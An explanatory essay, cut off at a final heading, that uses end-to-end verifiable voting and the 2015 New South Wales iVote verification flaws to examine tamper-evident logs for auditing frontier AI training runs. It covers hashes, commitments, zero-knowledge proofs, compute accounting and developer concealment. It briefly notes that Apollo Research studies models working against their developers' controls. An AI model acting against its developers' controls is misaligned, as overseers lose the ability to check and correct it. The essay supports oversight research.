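# What Verifiable Voting and the iVote Failures Show About Tamper-Evident Logs for Auditing Frontier AI Training Runs

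## What would an audit of a training run have to prove?

A training run is the computation that uses data to set an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. In an audit of a training run, an outside auditor checks what the model's developer says about which data it used, how much computation it used, and whether it carried out other runs. Researchers have proposed that developers keep tamper-evident logs for this purpose, which are records in which anyone holding an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect later changes or deletions. Election researchers face a related problem, because they want voters to be able to check a result without trusting the computers that produced it. iVote, the internet voting system of the Australian state of New South Wales, offered voters such checks, but in 2015 and 2019 researchers showed that the checks could mislead.

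### What a training run is and what it leaves behind

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of data, measures how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, step *i* is

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the running notes that the training algorithm keeps between steps, d for the batch of data, and f for the training code with all its settings. The formula matters for auditing because someone who has the starting weights, the notes, the data and the code can in principle compute the step again.

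*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, at thousands or millions of steps on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI had already used more, training GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The research institute Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier language-model training has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it expects runs to reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. It estimates that the amount of computation has grown faster, by about five times a year.

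A run of this size leaves behind the training data, the code, the settings, and logs of which chips ran which job and when. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training, so that it can resume after a failure or compare versions. Shavit calls the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints a "training transcript", which someone could use to repeat portions of the run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre that both sides trust could use a full transcript to re-run parts of the training and confirm practically any property of it, including the model's architecture and its data.

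The developer supplies every item in that transcript.

### Why outsiders want more than the developer's word

Training runs look alike from the outside. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Anyone who wants to know what went into a model therefore has to see the developer's records or take the developer's word for it, unless the details leak, as the GPT-4 figures above did.

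There are reasons not to rely on a developer's word alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of their own systems. They also argue that developers have a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also gains from releasing it soon, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise argues that rules requiring developers to report on themselves do not replace external oversight. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, observe that claims in machine-learning papers also rest at first on trust in whoever did the training, since a sceptical reader would have to reproduce an expensive run to check them.

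Developers have begun to give outside auditors access, on terms the developers help to set. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A few weeks earlier, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI had announced a pilot with four outside groups, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers' controls. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, OpenAI offered Apollo material including selected checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records".

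Auditors who can see a company's records can't necessarily test them. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, and auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level, auditors spend months and receive samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment, and the highest includes tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure. In January 2026 the group judged that neither of these was feasible yet. It guessed, with stated uncertainty, that they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon.

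### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

Four cryptographic tools recur in both elections and AI auditing.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly find other data that match it. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the hash begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the hash to one that begins ef537f25.

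Suppose a developer writes a one-page list of the data sets in a training run and gives the auditor only the page's hash. A year later, the developer hands over the page, and the auditor hashes it and compares the result with the original hash. Matching hashes show that the page is exactly the same, whereas removing even one data set would make them differ. The same method works for checkpoints, but these are so large that hashing them from end to end would slow training down. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for avoiding this slowdown, in which the software splits the stored numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the AI chips, and then hashes the joined results into a single fingerprint.

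A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to compute a value from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the value came from that secret key and belongs to exactly that document. This identifies who vouched for a record, but it doesn't establish that the record is true, because a developer can also sign a false statement.

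A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing them, so that nobody can swap them later. A plain hash does not always keep the data hidden. If the document could only be one of a few dozen possibilities, an outsider can hash each one and see which matches. A simple commitment therefore hashes the data together with a long random number, which the developer keeps secret until it discloses the data.

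A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. In a well-known illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

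Developers could use such proofs to answer an auditor without revealing trade secrets. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the committed values resulted from training. Auditors can later ask for the value of a function they choose. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove this way than a single use of a finished model, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and much of it involves chance.

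### Four questions to ask of any record

An audit would have to prove that each entry in the training record was true when it was written, that no one changed it later, that nothing is missing, and that the record contains what the auditor needs to know. A record can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a log entry records that run 14 ran on 10,000 chips from 3 March to 2 May and used only data set D.

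The entry may have been false from the start. The developer may also have used data set E, carelessly or deliberately, and not recorded it. The false entry's hash and signature will still check out, because they verify only the entry's text, not what happened on the chips. Shavit assumes a developer that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. An auditor of such a developer needs evidence from outside the entry, such as a rerun of part of the training or traces stored on the chips.

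A hash lets an auditor detect changes to an entry only if the developer made them after sharing the hash. If the developer alters the entry in June to remove a mention of data set E, an auditor who received the hash in May will notice, but one who first receives it in July will not, since the developer can compute a new hash for the altered text.

Missing entries are harder to notice, because an unlogged run has no fingerprint to mismatch. To rule them out, an audit would have to prove completeness, meaning that the record contains everything it should. Even a large run can be hard to notice. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month, so one such run would take up little more than a day of the site's full capacity. Brundage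 and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things that audits at their two lower levels cannot detect. To find these runs, auditors would need compute accounting, which matches declared workloads to the total capacity of the known chips so that undeclared use shows up as a gap.

Finally, a record may be true, unaltered and complete, and still be of little use. Monitoring of training could establish features of the data and settings, and the amount of computation, which matters because some laws attach duties to it. It would not by itself establish whether the resulting model is safe to release. An audit can also fail because it examines the wrong records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a model's final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, because these arose much earlier in development.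 By December 2026 Apollo was in dispute with OpenAI over this point. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had confined the assessment to "one part of one model's training", Faisal reported. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access it intended to give, and said that discussions were continuing. If Meinke is right, Apollo could not answer the question it set out to answer even with flawless records of that part.

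### iVote, and what its failure is evidence of

The New South Wales Electoral Commission first used iVote at the 2011 state election, mainly to let blind and low-vision people vote unaided. It took over 47,000 votes, according to iTnews' *Online voting the other winner in NSW election*. The vendor Scytl developed a new version with the Commission for 2015. It was open from 16 to 28 March, and 283,699 of 4,561,234 voters used it, according to the NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on the Conduct of the 2015 State General Election* (2015). The Commission used a redesigned iVote again in 2019. In 2015, voters could telephone a service that read their vote back to them, and each received a short code to check after polls closed that the count included their vote. Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, examined the system during the election and found serious flaws,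 some of them in these checks. Flaws in such checks are relevant to training runs because an auditor reading a developer's log, like a voter using the telephone service, relies on something that somebody else controls to learn what happened inside computers they did not see.

The 2015 iVote system in New South Wales did not have end-to-end verifiability, which researchers define as the ability of voters and the public to detect a wrong result even if every election computer is dishonest. Its failures therefore do not show that verifiable voting in this sense was tried and failed. The Commission presented iVote's checks as verification but did not claim that they met this standard. *iVote Strategy for the NSW State General Election 2015* (Brightwell, 2015), the Commission's own planning document, called the approach a "partial" form of end-to-end verification. Each voter could check his or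 her own vote, and the Commission planned to publish the full list of formal votes so that anyone could redo the count. But the public could not check whether the votes on that list were the votes people had cast, and had to rely on the Commission and the auditors it engaged for that assurance.

This was a deliberate choice. Brightwell described the stronger approach as unproven in elections of this size and complexity, and objected that it would require the public to trust the few cryptographers able to follow the mathematics. Halderman and Teague, who were much more critical of iVote, also noted that its verification was not based on any peer-reviewed end-to-end verifiable scheme. iVote's failure in 2015 is therefore much better evidence about a weaker arrangement, in which the body that runs the system also provides the means of checking it, than about end-to-end verifiable voting.

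## How can voters check an election without trusting its computers?

A voting computer that secretly alters votes can show the same on-screen confirmation as one that records them correctly, and in a recount both will repeat their first total. End-to-end verifiable systems, which New South Wales decided against in 2015, therefore give voters and the public evidence that they can examine with other equipment. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) divides verification into three checks. The cast-as-intended check lets a voter confirm that the vote sent contains her choices. The recorded-as-cast check lets her confirm that the election authority stored that vote unaltered. Universal verifiability lets anyone confirm that the authority counted all the recorded votes, and only those, correctly.

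### One vote from the screen to the count

Suppose Maria chooses candidate A on her laptop. The laptop encrypts her choice with the election's public key, so only the holders of the matching secret key can read it. As in a commitment, the laptop also mixes in a fresh random number, so two votes for A look different and an outsider can't find Maria's choice by trying each candidate. Maria gets a receipt, which is a short hash of her encrypted vote.

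The authority publishes every encrypted vote it receives on a public list. Maria looks for her code there, and if she finds it, she knows the authority holds the vote her laptop sent. This works only if everyone sees the same list. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2020) assumes such a list and treats building one as a separate problem.

The receipt must not reveal the vote. If Maria could use it to prove that she chose A, someone buying votes could ask to see it before paying, and a violent partner could demand to see it. Elections therefore need what researchers call receipt-freeness, which means a voter cannot prove how she voted even if she helps the person who wants the proof. This rules out the simplest way to make an election checkable, publishing each voter's name beside their choices.

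The authority can count the encrypted votes in two main ways. One is to add them up while they are still encrypted. Let *v* be 1 for a vote for A and 0 for any other vote. A common method encrypts *v* as a pair of numbers:

E(v, r) = (g^r, g^v · h^r)

Here *r* is the fresh random number, *h* is the election's public key and *g* is another fixed public number. If someone multiplies two such pairs together, part by part, the exponents add:

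E(v₁, r₁) × E(v₂, r₂) = E(v₁ + v₂, r₁ + r₂)

Anyone can multiply all the pairs on the public list and get an encryption of A's total. The key holders decrypt only this total and publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted it correctly. Each voter's device must also prove in zero knowledge that its *v* is 0 or 1, because otherwise a single ballot could add fifty votes.

Adding encrypted votes together works well for yes-or-no choices but much less well for ranked ballots, such as those in New South Wales, because officials need each ranking intact to distribute preferences. The other method, shuffling, keeps the ballots whole. Several servers in turn reorder and re-encrypt the list of votes so that nobody can match the new list to the old. Each server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that its output contains exactly the votes it received. The key holders then decrypt the individual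 votes, which nobody can now link to voters, and prove that they decrypted them correctly. These checks work only if the proofs are sound, and in 2019 researchers found faulty shuffle and decryption proofs in a Swiss system from Scytl, iVote's vendor.

A correct count can still include votes that no eligible person cast. Bernhard and colleagues therefore say that people should also be able to check the list of those who voted, so that nobody can add ballots for citizens who stayed at home. A related dispute arose in Estonia, which has had online voting since 2005. According to ERR News' *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting*, the researcher Ago Samoson wrote that someone could insert new ballots when officials remove superseded votes and make the rest anonymous, and that auditors had no software for detecting this. The State Electoral Office replied that auditors had checked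 that stage by hand. Voters cannot settle the dispute by checking their own votes, because an inserted ballot would not belong to any of them.

### Finding out what the device encrypted

Maria's receipt shows that the authority has what her laptop sent, but her laptop may have encrypted a vote for B. She can't read the encrypted vote herself, so she needs help from something other than the laptop. Designers have found three main ways to provide it.

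In a Benaloh challenge, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, the laptop first encrypts the vote and commits to the result by showing its hash. Maria decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it only after the laptop has shown the hash. If she challenges it, the laptop must reveal the random number it used. Maria then uses a second program to encrypt a vote for A with that number and checks whether she gets the same result. She has to discard the challenged ballot and start a new one, because the random number would prove to anyone how she had voted. She can challenge as many ballots as she likes before casting one.

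A cheating laptop must commit to a ballot before Maria reveals whether she will open it. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026) describes a voting scheme built on a similar choice, in which each honest audit catches a cheat with probability 1/2. The chance of escaping *k* independent audits is 2^−k, or about one in a thousand for ten audits. The assurance is statistical because a voter never opens the ballot she casts. It also requires that the laptop be unable to predict her decisions. If Maria always challenges one ballot and then casts the next, her challenge gives her no protection. The program that checks the opened ballot must also be independent of the laptop.

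Swiss voters use return codes instead. Before the election, each voter receives a sheet by post with a different code beside each candidate, and no two voters' sheets are the same. After Maria votes for A, the system sends back a code, and she compares it with the one printed next to A. If her laptop had sent a vote for B, she would receive the code for B. The sheet must be independent of the laptop and of anyone who controls it. If the codes leaked from the printer or the post, a compromised laptop could send a vote for B and still display the code for A. Long ballots also require long code sheets, and secure printing costs money.

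Estonia has used the third method, a check on a second device, since 2013. Hilt, Sein and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Voter Perception of Cast-as-Intended Verifiability in the Estonian I-Vote Protocol*. After someone votes, their computer displays a QR code containing the random number used to encrypt the vote and a reference to the vote. An app on the voter's phone uses the reference to fetch the encrypted vote from the server and checks the voter's signature on it. The app then finds the candidate's name that gives the same result when encrypted with that random number, and displays it. Because a voter could use the random number to prove their vote to a buyer, the check is available for only 30 minutes after voting, and voters can replace their vote later.

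The Estonian check fails if the same attacker controls both devices. Separate organisations should also write the two programs, since a dishonest supplier of both could make the phone show whatever the voter expected to see. Secrecy also depends on the phone, because it displays the vote. iVote's telephone service in 2015 relied on a similar separation, but used a phone call instead of an app. Bernhard and colleagues argue that whenever a check relies on trusting some person, software or hardware, the voter or auditor should be free to choose which to trust.

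Ease of use may matter as much as the cryptography. Hilt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared how well people detected manipulation with the three methods. People did best with return codes and second best with the Benaloh challenge. Hilt and colleagues caution that participants had to report problems through the system they suspected.

### How many voters need to check

Suppose a dishonest system alters *m* votes, and each altered vote has a probability *p* of being exposed by its voter. A single altered vote escapes with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent of one another, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance that at least one voter exposes the fraud is

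1 − (1 − p)^m

For p = 2% and m = 100, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. It falls to 18% with only 10 altered votes and reaches 99% with 228. The chance does not depend on the size of the electorate, so a 2% rate is as likely to expose 100 altered votes in a whole country as in a town. This helps in large elections, where changing the winner usually takes thousands of votes, but close local contests get less protection because fewer altered votes can change the result.

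The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that voters decide independently whether to check. If the voters behind the 100 altered votes either all check or all fail to check, the chance of exposure drops from 87% to 2%. The cheater must also be unable to predict who will check. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to single out the votes of people unlikely to verify by hand. For those votes, *p* could be close to zero even if the average voter checks quite often. Finally, voters must notice the problem and report it, because *p* counts only checks that lead to a report.

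Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues measured how often voters review their printed ballots and report errors. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* they set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to try what the researchers described as a new type of voting machine. Participants made their choices on a touch screen, took a printed ballot and carried it to a scanner. The researchers had modified the machines to change one contest on every printout. Without any prompting, 40% of participants reviewed the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong, so at most about one in six of those who reviewed it reported a problem.

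Detection rose to an average of 14% when poll workers told people after voting to review their ballots. When participants also received a written list of candidates to vote for, 73% of those who stuck to the list reported the error. The 73% is evidence that people can find errors when they have something to compare their ballots against. It is less useful as a forecast for real elections, because the stakes are higher and few voters bring a list someone else gave them.

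In Estonia's 2023 election, voters verified 5.5% of online votes, although Hilt and colleagues report that 68.3% of online voters surveyed knew they could. In the 2024 European election, nearly 10% of online voters verified their votes, the highest rate to that date, according to *I-voting* (2025), a page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA). These rates matter because many Estonians vote online. Valimised.ee (2025), the official elections site, reports that 270,818 of the 594,117 votes in the October 2025 local elections were cast online.

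These rates count everyone who used the app, but the formula requires the number who would also notice a wrong name and report it. If everyone who checked in 2023 would have done so, the chance of exposing 100 randomly altered votes would have been above 99%, but if only one in six would have, as in Ann Arbor, it would have been about 60%. The comparison is loose because the Estonian app shows a single candidate, whereas the Michigan ballots held many contests. Still, interviews with Estonian voters give some reason to doubt the higher figure. Hilt and colleagues interviewed 13 who had voted online, and most did not know the check exists to catch a manipulated voting device. Some thought it was there to catch their own mistakes. Thirteen interviews can't establish how common that belief is, but a voter who holds it may see the wrong name, assume she misclicked, and vote again without telling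 anyone.

Even successful detection may produce very few complaints. In the example with p = 2% and m = 100, the expected number of reports is two. The Michigan researchers consider a contest with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. If voters correct 20% of misprinted ballots, a fraud just large enough to change the winner produces an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place, which they judge too few to raise alarms. If voters correct 80%, the average rises to 20.

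### What happens when a voter complains

Officials who receive complaints from two voters have to decide whether the system is rigged or the voters are confused or lying. Researchers use "dispute resolution" to mean a system's ability to let a third party decide this correctly. Checks on individual votes create such disputes because only the voter knows what she cast. Basin and colleagues point out that universal verifiability doesn't, because anyone who doubts that a published proof has failed can run the check again.

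They distinguish two disputes about the public list. A voter may say that the authority did not record her ballot, or that it recorded a ballot she never cast. A good system should let an honest voter convince others that the authority is at fault, and should keep false accusations against an honest authority from succeeding.

A signed receipt lets a voter prove that her vote is missing. If the authority signs the code it sends Maria and the code later fails to appear on the list, she can show the receipt to anyone. She could not have forged it, because she doesn't have the authority's secret key, and this also protects the authority from false claims. But the authority could take Maria's ballot and never send a receipt, leaving her without evidence. Basin and colleagues therefore add a requirement of timeliness, meaning that by the end of the election, either the authority has recorded the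 voter's ballot correctly or the voter has evidence against the authority. They prove that this is possible only under strong assumptions, for example that certain messages never get lost on the network. Polling places have an advantage here, because witnesses can watch a voter put her ballot into the box, and online voting has no such witnesses.

Disputes over the cast-as-intended check are even harder to resolve. If Maria chooses A and her challenged ballot opens as a vote for B, she has good reason to distrust her laptop. Other people have little reason to, because a troublemaker who chose B could make the same complaint and the opened ballot would look the same. In 2017 Bernhard and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a voting system could provide independently verifiable evidence that it had cast a ballot incorrectly.

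### Software independence and evidence-based elections

Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a test, called software independence, that can be applied to any voting system. A system passes if people can detect a wrong election result caused by a bug or hidden change in its software, even when nobody has noticed the bug or change itself. Their stronger version also requires that officials be able to correct the result without rerunning the election. End-to-end verifiable systems aim to meet the basic test and to make wrong results caused by hardware, staff or vendors detectable too.

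The definition does not specify what people should rely on instead of the software. Bernhard and colleagues note that a paper-based system also fails to produce convincing evidence if nobody ensures that the paper trail is complete and intact. In the 2016 US presidential election, about three quarters of voters used systems with paper records they could verify, but according to the group, no state had adequate laws to ensure that officials preserved those records.

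Philip Stark and David Wagner's proposal for evidence-based elections combines two audits. A compliance audit first checks whether the paper trail is trustworthy by examining custody logs, registration records, physical security and the number of ballots. A risk-limiting audit then tests the announced result against the paper. Auditors draw ballots at random until they have strong statistical evidence that the announced winner is right, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result. Narrower margins require larger samples. When auditors draw single ballots without comparing each with the machine's record of it, halving the margin roughly quadruples the expected sample.

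That guarantee depends on the paper being correct. If a machine prints B when the voter chose A, a perfect hand count of the printouts will confirm the wrong result, and only the voters could have noticed the error. This is why the low reporting rate in Michigan matters even where officials audit every election. An auditor who only checks a sample of a training log's entries against the rest of the log faces the same limit.

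### An election that nobody could count

These checks do not guarantee that an election will produce a result. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional society of academic cryptographers, held its 2025 election from 17 October to 16 November on Helios, a web-based system designed for end-to-end verifiability. Three trustees each held a share of the secret key. Helios needed all three shares to decrypt the tally, and one trustee lost his. In an announcement reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the society called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it was technically impossible to obtain the outcome. It scheduled a second election from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

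This was a failure of availability, since the system could not deliver a result when people needed it. There is no evidence of a failure of integrity, because nobody altered the votes or announced a false winner. The count required all three shares so that no two trustees could read individual votes together, but this also let any one trustee block the result, by accident or on purpose. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the society now requires only two of the three shares. The count can therefore go ahead if one share is lost, but two trustees acting together could read the votes.

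Commitments to training data carry a similar risk. A developer that loses the random number behind a commitment can no longer show what it committed to, and an auditor may not be able to tell whether the loss was an accident.

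## How could iVote's vote checking be misled in 2015?

Halderman and Teague described several ways a voter could have called iVote's checking service in 2015 and heard the right vote while the count included a different one. The New South Wales Electoral Commission's first public statement about the service also did not mention hundreds of failed calls, which became known the following year.

### Four steps and four systems

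A voter registered online, by telephone or on a Commission computer in a polling place. She received an eight-digit iVote ID and chose a six-digit PIN. She logged in with these two numbers and voted, and iVote gave her a 12-digit receipt number. If she voted online, her browser encrypted the vote and sent it to the voting server, which forwarded a copy to a separate verification service.

The other two steps were optional. Until the polls closed, she could call the verification service, enter all three numbers, and hear an automated voice read out her vote. Later she could enter her receipt number on a Commission website, which showed whether the count included a vote with that number.

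Four computer systems supported these steps. Wilkins (2018), in *Report on the Security of the iVote System*, listed who was responsible for each.

| System | Built by | Run by | Hosted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Credential management | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Core voting | Scytl | Scytl and the Commission | Secure Logic |
| Verification | Commission | AC3 | AC3 |

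Secure Logic and AC3 are Australian companies. The Commission planned to buy the verification system from an outside supplier, but the winning bidder withdrew, so the Commission built it itself.

In its report on the election, the NSW Electoral Commission explained that it used the telephone so that a virus on the voter's computer could not alter her vote and then hide the change when she checked.

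However, the voter heard the copy held by AC3, while the Commission counted the copy in the core voting system, so someone had to confirm that the two sets of votes matched. PwC's *Post Implementation Review of the iVote Project* (2015), which the Commission ordered from the accounting firm, describes this check, which took place on 1 April, four days after the polls closed. Commission staff encrypted the core system's votes again with the same keys and compared them with AC3's copies. Two computer scientists chosen by the Commission repeated the comparison while PwC and party observers watched, and confirmed that the votes matched. PwC noted no problems with the procedure, but it gave no assurance that iVote's software was accurate.

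### What Halderman and Teague could inspect

Halderman and Teague examined iVote without being invited to. The Commission had not published iVote's server code, so they studied the system's design documents and the code it sent to visitors' browsers. They were not eligible to vote in New South Wales and went no further than the login screen of the real system.

The researchers ran their tests on the Commission's public practice site, after confirming that it used substantially the same browser code as the real voting site, and altered only their own mock votes. In a blog post during the election, Princeton CITP's *Security flaw in New South Wales puts thousands of online votes*, they noted that breaching the real voting process carried a penalty of three years in prison.

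They found that the voting page loaded code from an outside analytics company, and that this code could let third parties alter votes. At about 2 p.m. on Friday 20 March, they reported this to CERT Australia, the national computer emergency response team, which told the Commission. The Commission removed the code around midday on Saturday. By then voting had been open for five days, and people had cast about 66,000 votes.

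Halderman and Teague write that they made their findings public after the Commission had fixed the problem, but according to the Commission's report, they had also sent their confidential account to media outlets on the Friday.

The last seat in the Legislative Council, the state's upper house, was decided by 3,177 votes, less than 5% of the votes cast while the page was exposed. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but it hasn't been ruled out. Vote checking is meant to settle this kind of doubt, but iVote's check could do so only if it would have revealed altered votes.

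### Where the check could fail

The design relied on voters having time to check their votes. The telephone service closed at 6 p.m. on 28 March, when the polls did, so people who voted in the last few minutes had little or no time to call. PwC reports that anyone already using the voting site at 6 p.m. had another hour to finish. Anyone who voted during that hour could not check their vote, and an attacker would have known this in advance.

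The Commission also assumed that the telephone was independent of the voter's computer. But voters learned how to check their votes from the website where they cast them. An attacker who controlled that page could have changed the instructions to send voters to a fake service. Swiss voters' code sheets avoid this weakness because they arrive by post.

To check her vote, a voter needed a genuine receipt number, which the voting page also supplied. A manipulated page could withhold the number, leaving her unable to check, or show a false one. If she called with a false number, she would retrieve no vote and could not tell whether her vote was missing or she had copied a digit wrongly.

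A fourth assumption was that each voter who called heard a different vote. Suppose Anna and Ben both want to give their first preference to party A and mark nothing else. Anna votes, and an attacker who has interfered with Ben's registration arranges for him to receive Anna's numbers. If both call, both will hear Anna's vote for party A and be satisfied. The attacker can then replace Ben's vote with one for another party. Researchers call this a clash and had described the general problem in 2012.

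A clash works only if the two voters' choices match. Matches are plausible even in New South Wales, where people can rank many candidates, because many voters mark a single preference. Halderman and Teague also cite studies from neighbouring Victoria in which about 40% of voters followed their party's recommended ranking exactly. A wrong guess by the attacker means Ben will hear a vote he did not cast if he calls, but he will notice nothing if he only looks up his receipt number on the website.

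Clashes would also have been harder to arrange than the other deceptions, because they required control over some people's registration as well as their voting. Halderman and Teague believed the method would have worked against iVote, but they could not test it without interfering with real votes.

Even a voter who reached the real service with her own numbers had to trust that the vote it read out was the one stored. If someone had compromised both the verification service and the voting server, the service could have read out the vote she intended while both systems stored a different one. The comparison on 1 April, which could detect a change to only one set of votes, would still have found that the two sets matched.

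Different companies hosted the two systems, which made this harder. But the separation was incomplete, because the Commission had built the verification system and helped run the core voting system. PwC also reports that AC3's employee used a Commission laptop to download the verification votes after the election. An auditor who compares two training logs kept by the same developer has a similar problem, since the developer could have put the same false entry in both.

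Teague, Culnane and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Submission to the inquiry into iVote* that more separation would have reduced voters' secrecy. If the Commission had hosted the verification service, the same staff or the same malicious software might have reached both sets of votes. The Commission instead placed the service with an outside company, which could then read the votes.

A vote could also be left out of the count after the person had heard it read back. Officials removed some votes before counting, for instance when someone had cancelled an online vote and cast another. Outsiders could not check that they had removed the right ones. Teague and colleagues could find no official figure for how many votes this affected.

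The last weakness was that iVote lacked dispute resolution, which the previous section described. If a voter complained that she had heard the wrong vote, neither she nor the Commission could show whether she had chosen a different one.

iVote also lacked receipt-freeness: a voter could sell her vote by giving her three numbers to a buyer, who could phone in and hear how she had voted. The Commission assured voters that they could escape pressure by cancelling a vote and casting a new one, but the website that looked up receipts required no login, so anyone with the original receipt number could discover that the vote no longer counted.

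### What 64 mismatches would have meant

Suppose someone had altered 3,177 votes, the same number as the margin for the last seat. If 2% of voters checked, about 64 of them would have heard a vote they had not cast:

0.02 × 3,177 ≈ 64

By the detection formula in the previous section, voters would almost certainly have checked at least one altered vote. But to detect the fraud, officials would also have had to recognise the resulting complaints as signs of it.

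Some honest voters complain by mistake, because they misremember a long list of preferences or press the wrong button. If 2% of iVote users called to check their votes, there would be about 5,700 callers. If 1% of them complained in error, the Commission would receive about 57 complaints in an honest election and about 120 in the altered one. An official who knew that 57 was normal would investigate.

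But 2015 was the first state election with this check, so nobody knew how many complaints were normal. The same 120 complaints could have come from an honest election in which about 2% of callers made mistakes.

Clashes would make the signal weaker still. Let *c* be the share of voters who check, *m* the number of altered votes, and *q* the share of those votes whose owners would hear somebody else's matching vote instead. The expected number of mismatches is

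c × m × (1 − q)

If *q* were 90%, the 64 mismatches would fall to about six. An official who scaled up from those six, knowing that 2% of voters had checked, would estimate 300 altered votes, which is about a tenth of the true number and far too few to account for the margin.

### What the Commission reported

After the election the Commission announced that 1.7% of iVote users, around 4,800 people, had used the verification service and that "none of them identified any anomalies with their vote". Use was low partly because only 34% of iVote users in the Commission's survey knew about the service. In slides published by WebRoots Democracy (2018), Ian Brightwell, the Commission's chief information officer in 2015, put satisfaction among those who used the service at 91%.

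Teague wanted to know how many people had tried to check their vote and failed to retrieve any vote. At a seminar in October 2015, a Commission official told her the number was "in the tens". In August 2016 the same official gave a parliamentary committee two other figures. Seven callers had pressed a button to report that the vote they heard was not the one they had cast, and two later said they had pressed it by mistake. Callers had also entered their credentials wrongly in 627 of 5,300 calls, or about 12%.

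Computerworld's *NSW’s eVoting system under fire* reported Teague's evidence to the committee that month. She argued that any claim about verification depends on "one number", the share of people who tried to verify and failed. She also argued that the Commission's original statement had left out everyone who could not retrieve a vote. She pointed to an entry in PwC's list of incidents, which records a fault in a signature file that "was preventing verification". The entry does not include a date or the number of callers affected. Teague and colleagues suspected that the 627 did not include those callers.

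The Commission's explanation for the 627 is plausible, because callers had to key in 26 digits, but it does not fully answer Teague's question. A false receipt number or a missing vote could also have left a caller unable to retrieve anything, and the Commission published no breakdown separating these causes from typing errors.

Teague and colleagues argued that a failure rate of about 10%, applied to all 280,000 iVote ballots, would have been enough to put the last seat in doubt. The failure rate should therefore have been public at the time, but it is a poor estimate of how many votes were wrong. It counts every mistyped number as a possible wrong vote, and a person whose first call failed may have succeeded on a second.

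They also compared the failures with the 2013 Senate election in Western Australia, where officials lost 1,370 paper ballots, about 0.1% of the total, told the public immediately and ran the election again. The comparison is a fair criticism of the Commission's openness but a weaker measure of harm, since those ballots were certainly lost, whereas most of the 627 calls may have been keying errors.

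At a checking rate of 1.7%, 3,177 altered votes would have produced about 54 mismatches, but callers reported seven. If callers had noticed and reported every mismatch, seven reports would be good evidence against simple alteration on that scale. If only one in six had done so, as in the Ann Arbor experiment with printed ballots, about nine reports would have been expected. People who choose to telephone are probably more attentive than that, but the figures still cannot rule out alteration on that scale, especially if some of the callers who retrieved nothing had had their votes altered.

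The election's only court challenge did not resolve this. The leader of a minor party brought it over other matters and later withdrew it.

### How the Commission answered its critics

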